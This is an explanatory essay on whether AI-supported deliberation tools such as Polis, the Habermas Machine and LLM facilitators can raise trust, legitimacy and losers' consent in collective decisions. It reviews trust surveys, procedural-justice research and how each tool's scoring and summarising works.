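# Can AI Tools Strengthen Trust in Collective Decisions? The Evidence on Technology-Supported Deliberation

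## Falling trust, and what trust, legitimacy and connection mean

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people give reasons and weigh others' views before making a collective decision. Citizens' assemblies deliberate, and town meetings sometimes do. In AI-supported deliberation, software collects, sorts, summarises or guides what participants say, but people still make the decision. Much of that software now uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn to read, summarise and write text from examples of it. An LLM can condense thousands of comments into a page, translate between participants, or draft a statement that both sides of an argument might accept.

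Many people who build or commission these tools hope the tools will repair institutional trust, meaning a person's expectation that a public body, such as a council or parliament, will act competently and fairly. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, begin their case for AI-supported deliberation by claiming that trust in government has declined across established and developing democracies. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, starts from a single American poll and concludes that governments should listen to residents before offering them a chatbot. Both arguments depend on what exactly has fallen and where, and on what "trust" covers, since a tool could improve people's opinion of one decision without changing their opinion of the government.

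### How far trust has fallen, and in what

The longest record comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked people since 1958 how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73% in 1958, 77% in 1964 and 36% in 1974, according to the historical table in the Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2024). The Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) puts it at 17% in September 2025, down from 22% a year earlier. About two thirds of the fall since 1964 had therefore happened by 1974, long before social media or LLMs.

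Gordon's figure of 27% comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government in spring 2026, down from 33% in 2025. In 2025, 47% did not trust it and 13% were neutral, according to the Partnership's *Trust in government remains low* (2025). The National Academy of Public Administration's *Building Trust in Government Pt 2* gives the Partnership's 2024 figure as 28%, so trust appears to have risen briefly in 2025 rather than fallen steadily since 2024. The published figures for 2022 differ, at 35% in the National Academy's account and 40% in the Partnership's own comparison, but both are well above the 2026 level.

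The Federal News Network's *The public's opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026) describes a Partnership poll of 1,000 adults from March and April 2026, probably the same one, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. With samples of about that size, chance alone would not usually produce a six-point drop, but it could easily produce the difference between 28% and 27%.

Not all pollsters find a drop. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* reports that trust in the federal government was low but stable from May 2025 to March 2026, nearly the same months over which the Partnership measured its six-point drop. Gallup asks whether people have a great deal or a fair amount of trust in each branch. Its *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for all three branches and for the government's handling of both domestic and international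 problems. Trust was already low in 2025, when Semafor's *Americans' trust in govt nears five-decade low, poll finds* (2025) listed 32% for the legislature, 41% for the executive and 49% for the judiciary. American trust figures for 2025 thus include 17%, 33% and 41%, depending on the question, so changes over time are meaningful only within a single series.

These series partly reflect who holds office. In Gallup's data, supporters of the party out of power trust the executive less than independents do. But independents' trust has also fallen by more than 20 points since the 1970s for every branch and policy area. Views of different parts of the same government can also move in different directions. *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that while the Partnership's headline figure fell, record shares of its respondents called most civil servants competent (65%) and committed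 to helping people like them (61%). Among Republicans, the share who saw civil servants as committed rose from 52% to 63% in a year, according to the Federal News Network.

Outside the United States, average trust has changed less in recent years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 33 of its member countries in 2025, mostly between September and November and mostly online, asking people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts answers of 6 or more as trust, which 40% of people gave, and answers of 4 or less as low or no trust, which 43% gave. In the 18 countries with comparable figures for all three waves of the survey, the trusting share went from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023 and back to 42.7% in 2025. Trends varied widely between countries. Trust rose by 22 points in Japan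 between 2021 and 2025, and fell in France between 2023 and 2025. The Partnership put the OECD's question to Americans, and its result of 27% would place the United States 31st of 39 countries, so American figures are a poor guide to democracies in general.

The European Union's own survey series, the Eurobarometer, asks more bluntly whether people tend to trust an institution or tend not to. For the spring 2025 wave, the European Commission (2025) interviewed 26,368 people face to face. It found that 52% trusted the EU, the highest share since 2007, and 36% trusted their national government. The OECD traces answers to the same question in Greece, where more than half of people trusted their government in 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics. By 2012, in the depths of the economic crisis, only 7% did, and the share stayed at or below 37% through 2023. A swing that large would hide the effect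 of any consultation exercise, so a trial of these tools needs a comparison group that lives through the same events.

Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues, in *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), pooled more than 3,000 surveys from over 140 countries, covering 1958 to 2019. They found that in democracies, trust in representative institutions (parliaments, governments, parties) has generally declined in recent decades, while trust in institutions that carry decisions out, such as the civil service, the courts and the police, has held steady or risen. The study supports the claim about trust in government for which Enríquez and colleagues cite it, but not the broader claim that people have stopped trusting public institutions.

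Current trust levels show the same pattern. In the OECD's 2025 wave, 63% of people trusted the police and 54% the courts. For local government the figure was 46%, six points higher than for national government, and in France the gap was thirty points. *National governments or EU institutions* (Dell'Anna, 2026) describes a separate survey of 27,000 people across the EU, which also found that the lower the level of government, the more likely people are to trust it. A town council that tries AI-supported deliberation therefore usually starts with more public trust than a national parliament would.

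The OECD regards the gap in trust between courts and political parties as normal, and even as a possible sign that citizens are judging institutions critically. That is a fair point, and it means that low trust does not always need "repair". Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with how much a process or institution deserves it. If a government has governed badly, lower trust is the right response, and a tool that raised trust again would do harm.

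### The gap between people who feel heard and people who do not

The clearest survey evidence connecting falling trust with participation comes from the OECD, which asked how much the political system allows "people like you" to have a say in what the government does. Among those who felt they had a say, 69% trusted the national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). That 47-point gap is much wider than the gap between government voters and everyone else (26 points) or between people without and with money worries (18 points). The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 68% believe voting influences what government does, but only 31% believe that people like them have a say.

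Advocates of participation often read this as cause and effect. In *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, Slachmuijlder (2025) quotes the same 69% and 22% from the OECD's previous report and takes the research to suggest that trust comes from "meaningful participation". The OECD also calls voice a driver of trust and writes that strengthening people's sense of it "could be a powerful lever".

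Giving people a say might raise their trust in government, but the survey can't show that it does. Respondents answered both questions in one sitting, and there was no experiment that gave a say to some of them and not others. The effect may well run the other way, because people who already trust the government tend to assume that it listens.

Or a third factor (a confounder) may affect both answers, and party is the obvious candidate. People who voted for a governing party are more likely to feel that they have a say (38% against 25%) and more likely to trust the government (54% against 28%). Even if feeling that they have a say made no difference to trust among either government voters or the rest, the group that feels it has a say would still be more trusting, because it contains more government voters. Using the OECD's averages, and assuming that government voters are roughly half the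 public, this would explain only about 4 points of the 47-point gap.

A general readiness to think well of others is a more serious alternative explanation for the link between voice and trust, because it could affect every answer a person gives. Among people with high trust in others, 54% trust the national government, compared with 14% among those with low trust in others. The OECD's statistical models adjust for this and for party, and the association between voice and trust remains. Such adjustment can remove the influence of a third factor that the survey measured, but it can't rule out reverse causation, in which people who already trust the government may be more likely to feel they have a voice.

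Having a say is also different from feeling that one has a say. A resident who has sat through six consultations and watched the council ignore them all may answer 0, while a neighbour who has never attended one answers 8. Even if feeling that they have a say makes people more trusting, an invitation to take part may not produce that feeling. The OECD's trend is weak evidence that trust has other sources too. In the countries with three waves of data, the share who felt they had a say barely moved (31%, 31%, 32%) while trust dipped and recovered.

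### Four judgements about one road

Trust is also only one of several things people might hope a better process will improve. For example, a town might vote on whether to close Mill Street to through traffic, after an online discussion in which software summarised residents' comments. If 600 voters want the street closed and 400 want it open, it closes.

Perceived legitimacy is a person's judgement that the town made this decision fairly and that people ought to accept it. Winners and losers can both make that judgement. Losers' consent is narrower because it covers only people who wanted a different decision but accept this one as fair. Political scientists developed the idea for elections, where democracy depends on the defeated side accepting the result peacefully. The two measures can differ widely. If all 600 winners and 100 of the 400 losers call the vote fair, then 70% of voters see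 the decision as legitimate, but losers' consent is 25%. A council that published only the 70% figure would hide how few of the losers, the people it most needed to convince, accepted the decision as fair.

Institutional trust concerns the council and what people expect it to do next. A shopkeeper on Mill Street who voted against the closure might think the vote was fair and accept the result, but still expect the council to mismanage the roadworks and forget her loading bay. Her neighbour might have trusted the council for thirty years but think this vote was unfair because the notice went up in August, when half the street was away.

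Social connectedness is how far people feel linked to, respected by and able to understand the others in a group or community. It can vary independently of what they think of the council. Cyclists and shopkeepers could finish the discussion sympathising with each other but convinced that the council had rigged it. They could also type their comments alone, to a program, and accept the outcome without ever learning who was on the other side. National polls measure something similar when they ask about trust in fellow citizens. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports Gallup figures showing that 51% of Americans trusted the American people's democratic judgement in 2026, down from 53% in 2025. Trust in officeholders and candidates rose from 41% to 42%, which suggests that the two need not move together, although both changes are tiny.

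### Fair treatment, and winning

The usual hope for AI-supported deliberation is that a fairer discussion will make the decision seem legitimate, so that the losers will accept it and in time trust the council more. Research on procedural fairness is the main reason to believe in the early steps. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people accept bad outcomes more readily when they had a voice and the authority treated them fairly. Tyler's interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), suggested that whether people saw those authorities as legitimate depended heavily on how fairly they felt they had been treated. People also seem to value a voice even when it cannot affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley,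 students received a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those who spoke too late rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. On Lind and Tyler's account, a hearing shows people that they count as members of the group, which they care about for its own sake.

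The main challenge is that people also judge a process by whether they won. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues accept that procedures have some effect but argue that it looks larger than it is. Someone who gets the decision she wanted is more willing to accept it and also judges the process to be fairer. Researchers who compare perceived fairness with acceptance will therefore find a strong relation between them, partly because winning raises both. Across many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some in real settings, Esaiasson and colleagues found that getting the preferred outcome was by far the strongest influence on acceptance.

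In the Mill Street case, approval was unanimous among the winners and 25% among the losers. This is roughly the pattern their argument predicts, and it would appear whether the software had run the discussion well or badly. A survey of all participants would therefore mostly measure how many of them had won. To learn whether the process itself had an effect, a researcher would have to compare the 400 losers with people who lost the same vote after a different kind of discussion.

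## How AI tools take part in a deliberation

On Mill Street, software summarised what residents wrote before they voted. Software can also map opinions, draft a statement for a group to endorse, or run the discussion. Each use involves choices that participants rarely see, such as which comments to show first or how to count support. Those choices can change what the council hears, so researchers who run trials comparing discussions with and without AI have to report which tool they used and how the organisers set it up.

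### Mapping opinions

The best-known opinion map is Polis, an open-source web application that dates from 2012. An organiser, called the convener, writes a short description of the issue and some opening statements. A resident who opens the page sees one statement at a time, such as "Mill Street is too dangerous for children to cycle on", and clicks agree, disagree or pass. She can add a statement of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but can't reply to anyone. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the designers left out reply threads because threads make it easier for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

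The software turns the votes into a map in four steps:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. Most people vote on only some statements, so the table has gaps. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and generally drops people who cast fewer than seven votes.
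3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most. Each person gets a position on a flat map, near others who voted the same way.
4. A clustering method (k-means) sorts the people on the map into groups. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones.

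The software does not process the text of the statements, so Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without modification in 2015, when civic technologists in Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. The map from that conversation split 1,238 people into supporters and opponents of Uber. One direction on the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the other about 6%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation.

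Polis uses a weighted lottery to choose which statement a participant sees next. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and worked out the weights from the source code. A statement gets more weight if it is new, if few people pass on it, if it separates the groups, and if many people agree with it. The software then squares the weights, which makes agreement matter a lot. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports scores 11/12 for agreement and one that everyone opposes scores 1/12, so, other things equal, the popular statement is 121 times as likely to come up next. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the ordering as based on divisiveness, but that is only one part of the formula. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug removed all the weighting, so a town that ran a conversation in 2024 and repeated it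 in spring 2026 could have shown residents quite different selections.

The convener matters at least as much as the formula. In Gelauff's data, the median convener wrote 23 opening statements. In about half the conversations, participants could not see new statements until the convener approved them. Conveners rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although a few very large conversations dominate that figure. Many rejections may be harmless. In the Uber conversation, moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. But the software did not notify people whose statements conveners rejected, so a resident whose objection to the road closure disappeared could not tell whether the convener considered it a duplicate or a nuisance.

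### Scoring a statement for support across groups

Organisers usually turn to Polis to find statements that opposing camps share. For this the software calculates what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. It first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups. Suppose the map has a group of 50 people, of whom 40 agree with a statement, and a group of 10, of whom 6 agree. The large group scores 41/52, or 0.79, and the small group 7/12, or 0.58. Their product is about 0.46, although 46 of the 60 people (77%) agree. This score is useful only for ranking statements within the same conversation and doesn't represent a share of participants. A second statement, with 35 supporters in the large group and 9 in the small one, has less support overall (73%) but ranks higher, with a score of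 0.58.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 make the estimate start at one half when nobody has voted. The multiplication gives small groups something close to a veto. If all 50 people in the large group agree and all 10 in the small one disagree, the score falls to 0.08 despite 83% support. The project presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. Whether it is good in a particular town depends on why the ten disagree. They might simply dislike cyclists, or they might be the only people who would lose access to their homes.

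Other platforms count differently. Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest approval rate in any group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that the two rules can disagree even when two statements have the same number of supporters. Their example has 100 people in groups of 70 and 30 (and leaves out the added 1 and 2):

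| | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Statement B | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis prefers statement B, which most of the larger group does not support. Remesh prefers A.

Both scores also depend on how people are grouped, and Polis's groupings are unstable. Each time new votes arrive, the software starts from its previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on earlier ones. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed from the published number in 42 of 112 conversations, though neither number is necessarily right. The method also never considers the possibility of a single group, so it looks for at least two even in a town that largely agrees. Blair and colleagues propose using many groupings instead of one. To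 score a statement, their method takes every other statement in turn, splits people into those who agree with it and those who don't, measures support for the scored statement on both sides, and averages the results.

A more basic objection to opinion maps is that they may not be deliberation. *Computing consensus* (2026) argues that the developers of Polis have redefined consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds. The criticism seems right about Polis on its own, because participants vote on each other's statements without having to give reasons or answer anyone else's. Taiwan's consultation process, vTaiwan, dealt with this by holding conversations before and after the online vote.

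### Writing a group statement

Polis can only rank sentences that somebody has already written, but the Habermas Machine writes new ones. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach understanding by talking. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question.

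Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph giving their opinion and reasons on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM then drafts, say, 32 possible group statements. A separate model, called a reward model, reads each member's paragraph and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member, combines the rankings as if the members had voted, and shows the group one or more of the top drafts. The members rank these drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The LLM uses the critiques to write new drafts, which go through the same simulated election and ranking by the members. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

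To combine the rankings, the system can use the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. Suppose five residents rank three drafts about Mill Street: close it, close it during school hours, or keep it open. Two residents rank the drafts in that order, and two rank them in the reverse order. The fifth prefers closing it during school hours, then closing it fully, then keeping it open. The school-hours draft wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though only one resident ranks it first.

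Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its narrowest win. Say there are seven voters, A beats B and B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 5, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, so it wins.

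A different counting rule could pick a different statement. Suppose the reward model predicts that, on an agreement scale from 1 to 7, four members would give draft A a 7 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give draft B a 5. Adding up the scores favours A, by 29 to 25. The Schulze method also picks A, because four of the five prefer it. A rule that counts only the least satisfied member's score, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, picks B. Whichever rule the designers choose, participants see a well-written paragraph but not the alternative. Tessler and colleagues think designers can adjust the rule openly, for instance to give minorities more weight. They are wary of adding up scores, partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option.

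Members rank only the drafts that survived the simulated election, so a member whose preferences the model predicts badly is less likely to see a draft she would have liked. General-purpose chatbots are not necessarily good at predicting rankings. According to *habermas machine*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the model that predicted rankings was about fifty times smaller than the one that wrote the drafts, yet it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading LLM of 2024 that had no special training for the task. Newer LLMs may well do better, but a council that builds its own version from an ordinary chatbot should test the predictions against real rankings before using it.

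The drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that very ambiguous group statements did not win over people who had started out opposed, and that they made supporters less enthusiastic. This gives some reason to doubt that the training rewarded statements too vague to offend anyone.

### Running the discussion

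The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform puts people in a video call and automates most of the moderator's work. Its developers built it for Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, give everyone balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and poll them before and after. The participants don't have to agree on anything. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had used the platform by December 2025.

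A participant joins a room of ideally 8 to 15 people and sees the current speaker, a queue of people waiting to speak, and an agenda with arguments for and against each proposal. She clicks a button to request a turn, which lasts 45 seconds by default. She can also interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone to speak. It also privately prompts anyone who has stayed silent for a while, typically three minutes. The group can vote to move on to the next topic, and the software usually moves them on once a topic has used 120% of its time.

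Early testers preferred this visible queue to a weighted one that shared speaking time slightly more equally but was harder to follow. The developers followed that preference, giving up a little equality for a procedure that people could check themselves.

The agenda is harder to check. Organisers vet the arguments in advance and decide which ones appear on screen by default. The AI tracks which of these the group has discussed least and sometimes prompts a participant for her view on one of them. This helps a group that has overlooked many of the arguments. But if the organisers never thought of the shopkeeper's loading bay, the AI won't prompt anyone to discuss it, and the discussion may look complete without it.

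People still handle the most delicate decisions. When software flags a comment as possibly abusive, it polls the room and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. At the end of a session, each room can write and rank questions for a panel of experts. An algorithm then picks a short list to represent the questions from all the rooms, and organisers can let an LLM merge similar questions into new ones. If they do, a group may spend a quarter of an hour refining a question and then hear the panel answer a version worded by the LLM.

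The platform prompts silent participants on fixed timers, but an LLM can decide whether to step in based on the conversation. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built such a facilitator for groups of three who had to choose among job candidates in a text chat. The software checks for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, GPT-5, an LLM from OpenAI, scores each of three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to someone who has gone quiet, and a "devil's advocate" message that argues for an alternative when the group seems to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message; otherwise, the facilitator stays silent. The system also discards the message if a participant posts something while GPT-5 is preparing it.

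If the summary scores 55, the nudge 74 and the devil's advocate 40, the facilitator nudges the quiet member. If the nudge had scored 69, the facilitator would have stayed silent, because the threshold is 70. Córdova and colleagues chose 70 because it counted as above moderate in their scoring guide for GPT-5, and they used pilot conversations to check that the facilitator spoke neither too often nor too rarely. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the scores depend on the LLM and the guide, and with a different model or a reworded guide, the same silence might score 60.

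In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator. About three in five participants received a nudge in the public version and one in four in the private version. Private messages may spare a shy person embarrassment, but the rest of the group can't tell what the software has encouraged her to say. The facilitated groups picked the right candidate more often, but a decision about Mill Street has no right answer that researchers know in advance. When an LLM plays devil's advocate on a public question, choosing which alternative to defend is a political act, and the organisers are responsible for it.

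### Interviewing people and summarising what they said

An AI interviewer is an LLM given a list of questions and instructions for following up. If the shopkeeper on Mill Street types that the closure would kill her business, the interviewer can ask how, and she might explain that lorries unload at her back door before nine in the morning. A questionnaire with fixed answers would record only "strongly oppose". The organiser influences the interviews mostly through the instructions. An interviewer that asks every opponent what would reassure them treats the closure as settled, while one that asks every supporter about the costs treats it as open to question. Each person sees only her own conversation, so she can't compare it with anyone else's.

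AI tools can help condense hundreds of interviews. *Talk to the City*, an open-source tool, uses LLMs to extract the main arguments from a large body of text and sort similar ones into clusters and subclusters. Readers explore the result as a map and click through to the subclusters that interest them. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) describes Cortico, a platform that starts from recorded group conversations instead of individual interviews. AI helps transcribe the recordings and find themes, and the public can listen to excerpts on a website with the speakers' consent. In the Newark Youth Voices project, young people led both the conversations and their interpretation.

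A point can get lost at the extraction step. An LLM might file the shopkeeper's answer as "closure would harm local businesses", which is accurate but drops the detail that matters most, since opening the street to lorries until nine might solve her problem. A link from the summary to her own words lets a council officer recover it. Links show whether each claim in the summary has a source, but they are less help with omissions, because an argument that the LLM never extracted has no link. To find omissions, someone has to pick transcripts at random and check whether the summary covers them.

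An LLM can also miss things because it never read them. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that the limit on how much text a model could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. Current LLMs can read far more, so the limit matters less now, but an organiser may still be unwilling to pay for a model to read all of a large consultation.

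Roy and colleagues want AI to organise material and point out patterns, but to refuse tasks that involve judging what other people feel or want. Taken literally, their rule would forbid the central step of the Habermas Machine, predicting how much each person would like a text. It would also be hard to reconcile with most summaries, because an LLM has to judge what speakers meant to decide whether two complaints are "similar". The rule is more useful as a guide to where people should check the AI's work.

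### What each tool does for Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that three democratic goals conflict: mass participation, political equality and real deliberation. Tessler and colleagues illustrate this trilemma with familiar examples. A mass vote achieves participation and equality, but voters needn't think or talk about the issue. Online forums let many people argue, but the loudest or best organised people dominate. A Deliberative Poll gives a few hundred people an equal and serious discussion, but is hard to extend to everyone else.

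Polis mainly makes it easier to participate. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had more than 33,000 participants and was held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018. Polis does less for equality than its scoring rule suggests. About a quarter of the people in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back, so many of them probably did not appear on the map.

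AI interviewers also make participation easier, because a program can hold thousands of conversations at once, and they let people give their reasons at length. However, participants don't have to listen to each other's reasons unless the organisers play them excerpts from other interviews.

The Stanford platform is built around equal and serious discussion, and makes it easier to repeat. In December 2022 it hosted 7,863 people from 32 countries in rooms that averaged about 11 people at a time, so each person heard only a tiny part of the whole conversation. An LLM facilitator could improve the discussion in each room, though the one Córdova and colleagues tested did not make members' contributions noticeably more equal in length.

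The Habermas Machine is meant to serve all three goals. Its counting rule can treat members equally, and members respond to a view that isn't their own during its rounds of critique. In principle, it could also take in opinions from a very large group. But as more opinions go into one statement, each critique can change it less. Members also exchange texts with a mediator rather than with each other.

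Organisers can also combine tools. In vTaiwan, as Roy and colleagues describe it, weekly meetings identified the issues, Polis collected votes, smaller groups turned the shared statements into recommendations, and officials turned those into policy. This covers more of the trilemma than any single tool does, but at each handover someone decides which concerns become Polis statements, which statements reach the meeting or which recommendations reach the minister. A resident who wants to know what happened to her point has to follow it through all of these decisions.

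## Three views of what the tools can do for trust

People who agree about how these tools work can still disagree about what the tools will do for trust. Many of the people who build them hope that if AI lets a government hear far more people in a fair process, those people will accept its decisions more readily and come to trust it. Critics worry that software that stands between citizens may make their decisions less legitimate. Others, including some who have run public consultations for years, think trust depends mostly on what a council does with what it hears, and that a better tool changes little by itself.

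Each view relies on a series of causes and effects, and one step can fail even if the others work. For example, AI might bring thousands more people into a fair discussion without making the losing side more willing to accept the result.

### Wider listening

Enríquez and colleagues argue that online discussion often goes badly because of four kinds of "friction". Cognitive frictions come from limited attention and biased reasoning. A resident may give up on an 80-page traffic study, or hear the same claim from three neighbours and count it as three pieces of evidence, although all three read it in the same leaflet. Social frictions come from hostility between camps and pressure within them, so people overestimate how extreme their opponents are and keep quiet about doubts their friends would dislike. Platform-design frictions come from features such as unlimited posting, which lets a few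 people dominate. Market-incentive frictions come from advertising, since a platform that sells attention earns more when people are angry. The four make each other worse. Someone overwhelmed by information, for instance, is more likely to fall back on party loyalty.

From there, the argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs reduce these frictions cheaply. They can prompt people to reflect, condense thousands of comments and moderate discussions, and each extra participant costs little. A citizens' assembly of 50 to 200 people needs a venue, trained facilitators and payments to members.
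2. Many more people can therefore deliberate, and on more equal terms.
3. Participants learn about the issue, take their opponents' concerns more seriously and see the process as fair.
4. People who see the process as fair accept its decisions more readily, even when they lose.
5. Acceptance grows into wider trust, partly because participants influence the people they know.

For the third and fourth steps, Enríquez and colleagues rely largely on research into deliberation without AI, in forums of a few hundred people at most. This is reasonable evidence about forums of that size, but the weak point is whether the benefits survive the increase in scale that AI is supposed to provide. In a room of ten, a participant can watch her argument change someone's mind, whereas in a consultation of 100,000 she may see only a summary. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI tools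 shows that components can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet that they work reliably in general use.

They also propose four principles to stop AI from doing citizens' work for them. A tool should preserve people's agency, which rules out hidden pressure towards a conclusion. It should encourage mutual respect, for instance by suggesting a less insulting way to make the same point. It should promote equality by helping people across languages and levels of literacy and by preventing anyone from dominating. And it should augment active citizenship, not replace it, so people get help finding information and stating their views but still do the judging.

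Enríquez and colleagues call the four principles necessary and sufficient for pro-democratic AI. They give transparency and accountability a supporting role, arguing that a manipulative system could be perfectly open about how it works. The four principles may be sufficient for judging software, but they are not sufficient for raising trust, because none of them requires a council to respond to what residents tell it.

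Supporters of wider listening also have some difficulty with the last principle. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement among things people have already said from AI that generates a consensus statement, which they think risks replacing human deliberation. Polis is the first kind. The Habermas Machine seems to be the second, although Enríquez and colleagues cite it as an example of how LLMs can identify agreement. For a group of five, its developers can fairly reply that members rank and criticise the drafts and make the final choice.

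Tessler and colleagues illustrate the appeal of faster deliberation with the American system for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, people questioned whether its rules were fair to different groups of patients. Over 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, experts, patients and advocates arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. If an AI mediator could do some of that work in a fraction of the time, governments could deliberate about many more decisions. Still, people may have accepted the formula partly because they had years to study the proposals and see them change.

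Because experiments with the Habermas Machine used groups of up to five, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers to include more people. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of 10. The AI would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of 10 tables, and finally one for all 10 clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level to see where a point had dropped out, but some points would still be lost. If 90% (an invented figure) of the minority's concerns survived each of the three rounds, about 73% would reach the final text.

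Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes the boldest version of the argument. Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, says elections carry very little data and asks how AI can increase "the bandwidth of human listening and agency". Tang also thinks the government has to give trust first. "To give no trust is to get no trust," Tang said in an award conversation at the Creative Bureaucracy Festival (2026).

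Tang's main example, described to a Canadian Senate committee in *A Good Enough Ancestor* (Tang, 2026), is an assembly on scam advertisements. In 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what the country should do about ads that used deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. Thousands volunteered, and the government chose 447 of them to resemble the population. They met online at tables of ten, with an AI facilitator that encouraged quiet members to speak but made no decisions. An idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine at the table. More than 85% of the assembly agreed with the final package, Tang says, and the rest could live with it. Parliament passed the new rules within months, and during 2025 scam ads of this kind fell by more than 90%.

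This case seems to include most of the chain, including the minority's consent. However, the account comes from the minister responsible, and people who volunteer for a government assembly may already trust the government more than most people do. Hardly any participants stood to lose from a crackdown on scams, so this was an easier test than closing Mill Street.

Tang makes a larger claim about Taiwan as a whole, saying in one talk that trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020 "because we kept listening". In another, Tang presents the same figures as approval ratings for two presidents, Ma Ying-jeou and Tsai Ing-wen, and credits part of Tsai's rating to Taiwan's success against the pandemic. In a third, Tang puts trust at 20% in 2018. If all these numbers measure roughly the same thing, about 50 points of the rise came between 2018 and 2020, years after the consultations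 began and around the time the pandemic arrived. Taiwan's success against the pandemic would explain that timing at least as well as listening does.

### Lost legitimacy

Enríquez and colleagues accept a common theory of deliberation, in which a collective decision gains its authority when free and equal people justify it to one another. The critics worry that AI, even when working normally, can interfere with this justification.

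The summary is the most obvious place where an AI tool can hide or distort what people said. Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult the public, points out in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses are about care for undocumented residents, but the AI files them under "access and affordability". It also reports a split between people who want rural clinics and people who want urban hospitals as broad support for more infrastructure. Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily tell that this has happened.

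Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that civil servants who have to digest an enormous consultation probably miss and distort a good deal of it. An LLM should therefore be compared with an official who has 4,000 comments to read. Weinberg proposes more or less this test, saying that governments should refuse to use a summarising tool unless independent testing shows that it protects dissenting and unusual views about as well as people do. Even a tool that passed would bring a new risk, because a hundred councils using the same LLM might all overlook the same kind of concern, while a hundred officials would make different mistakes.

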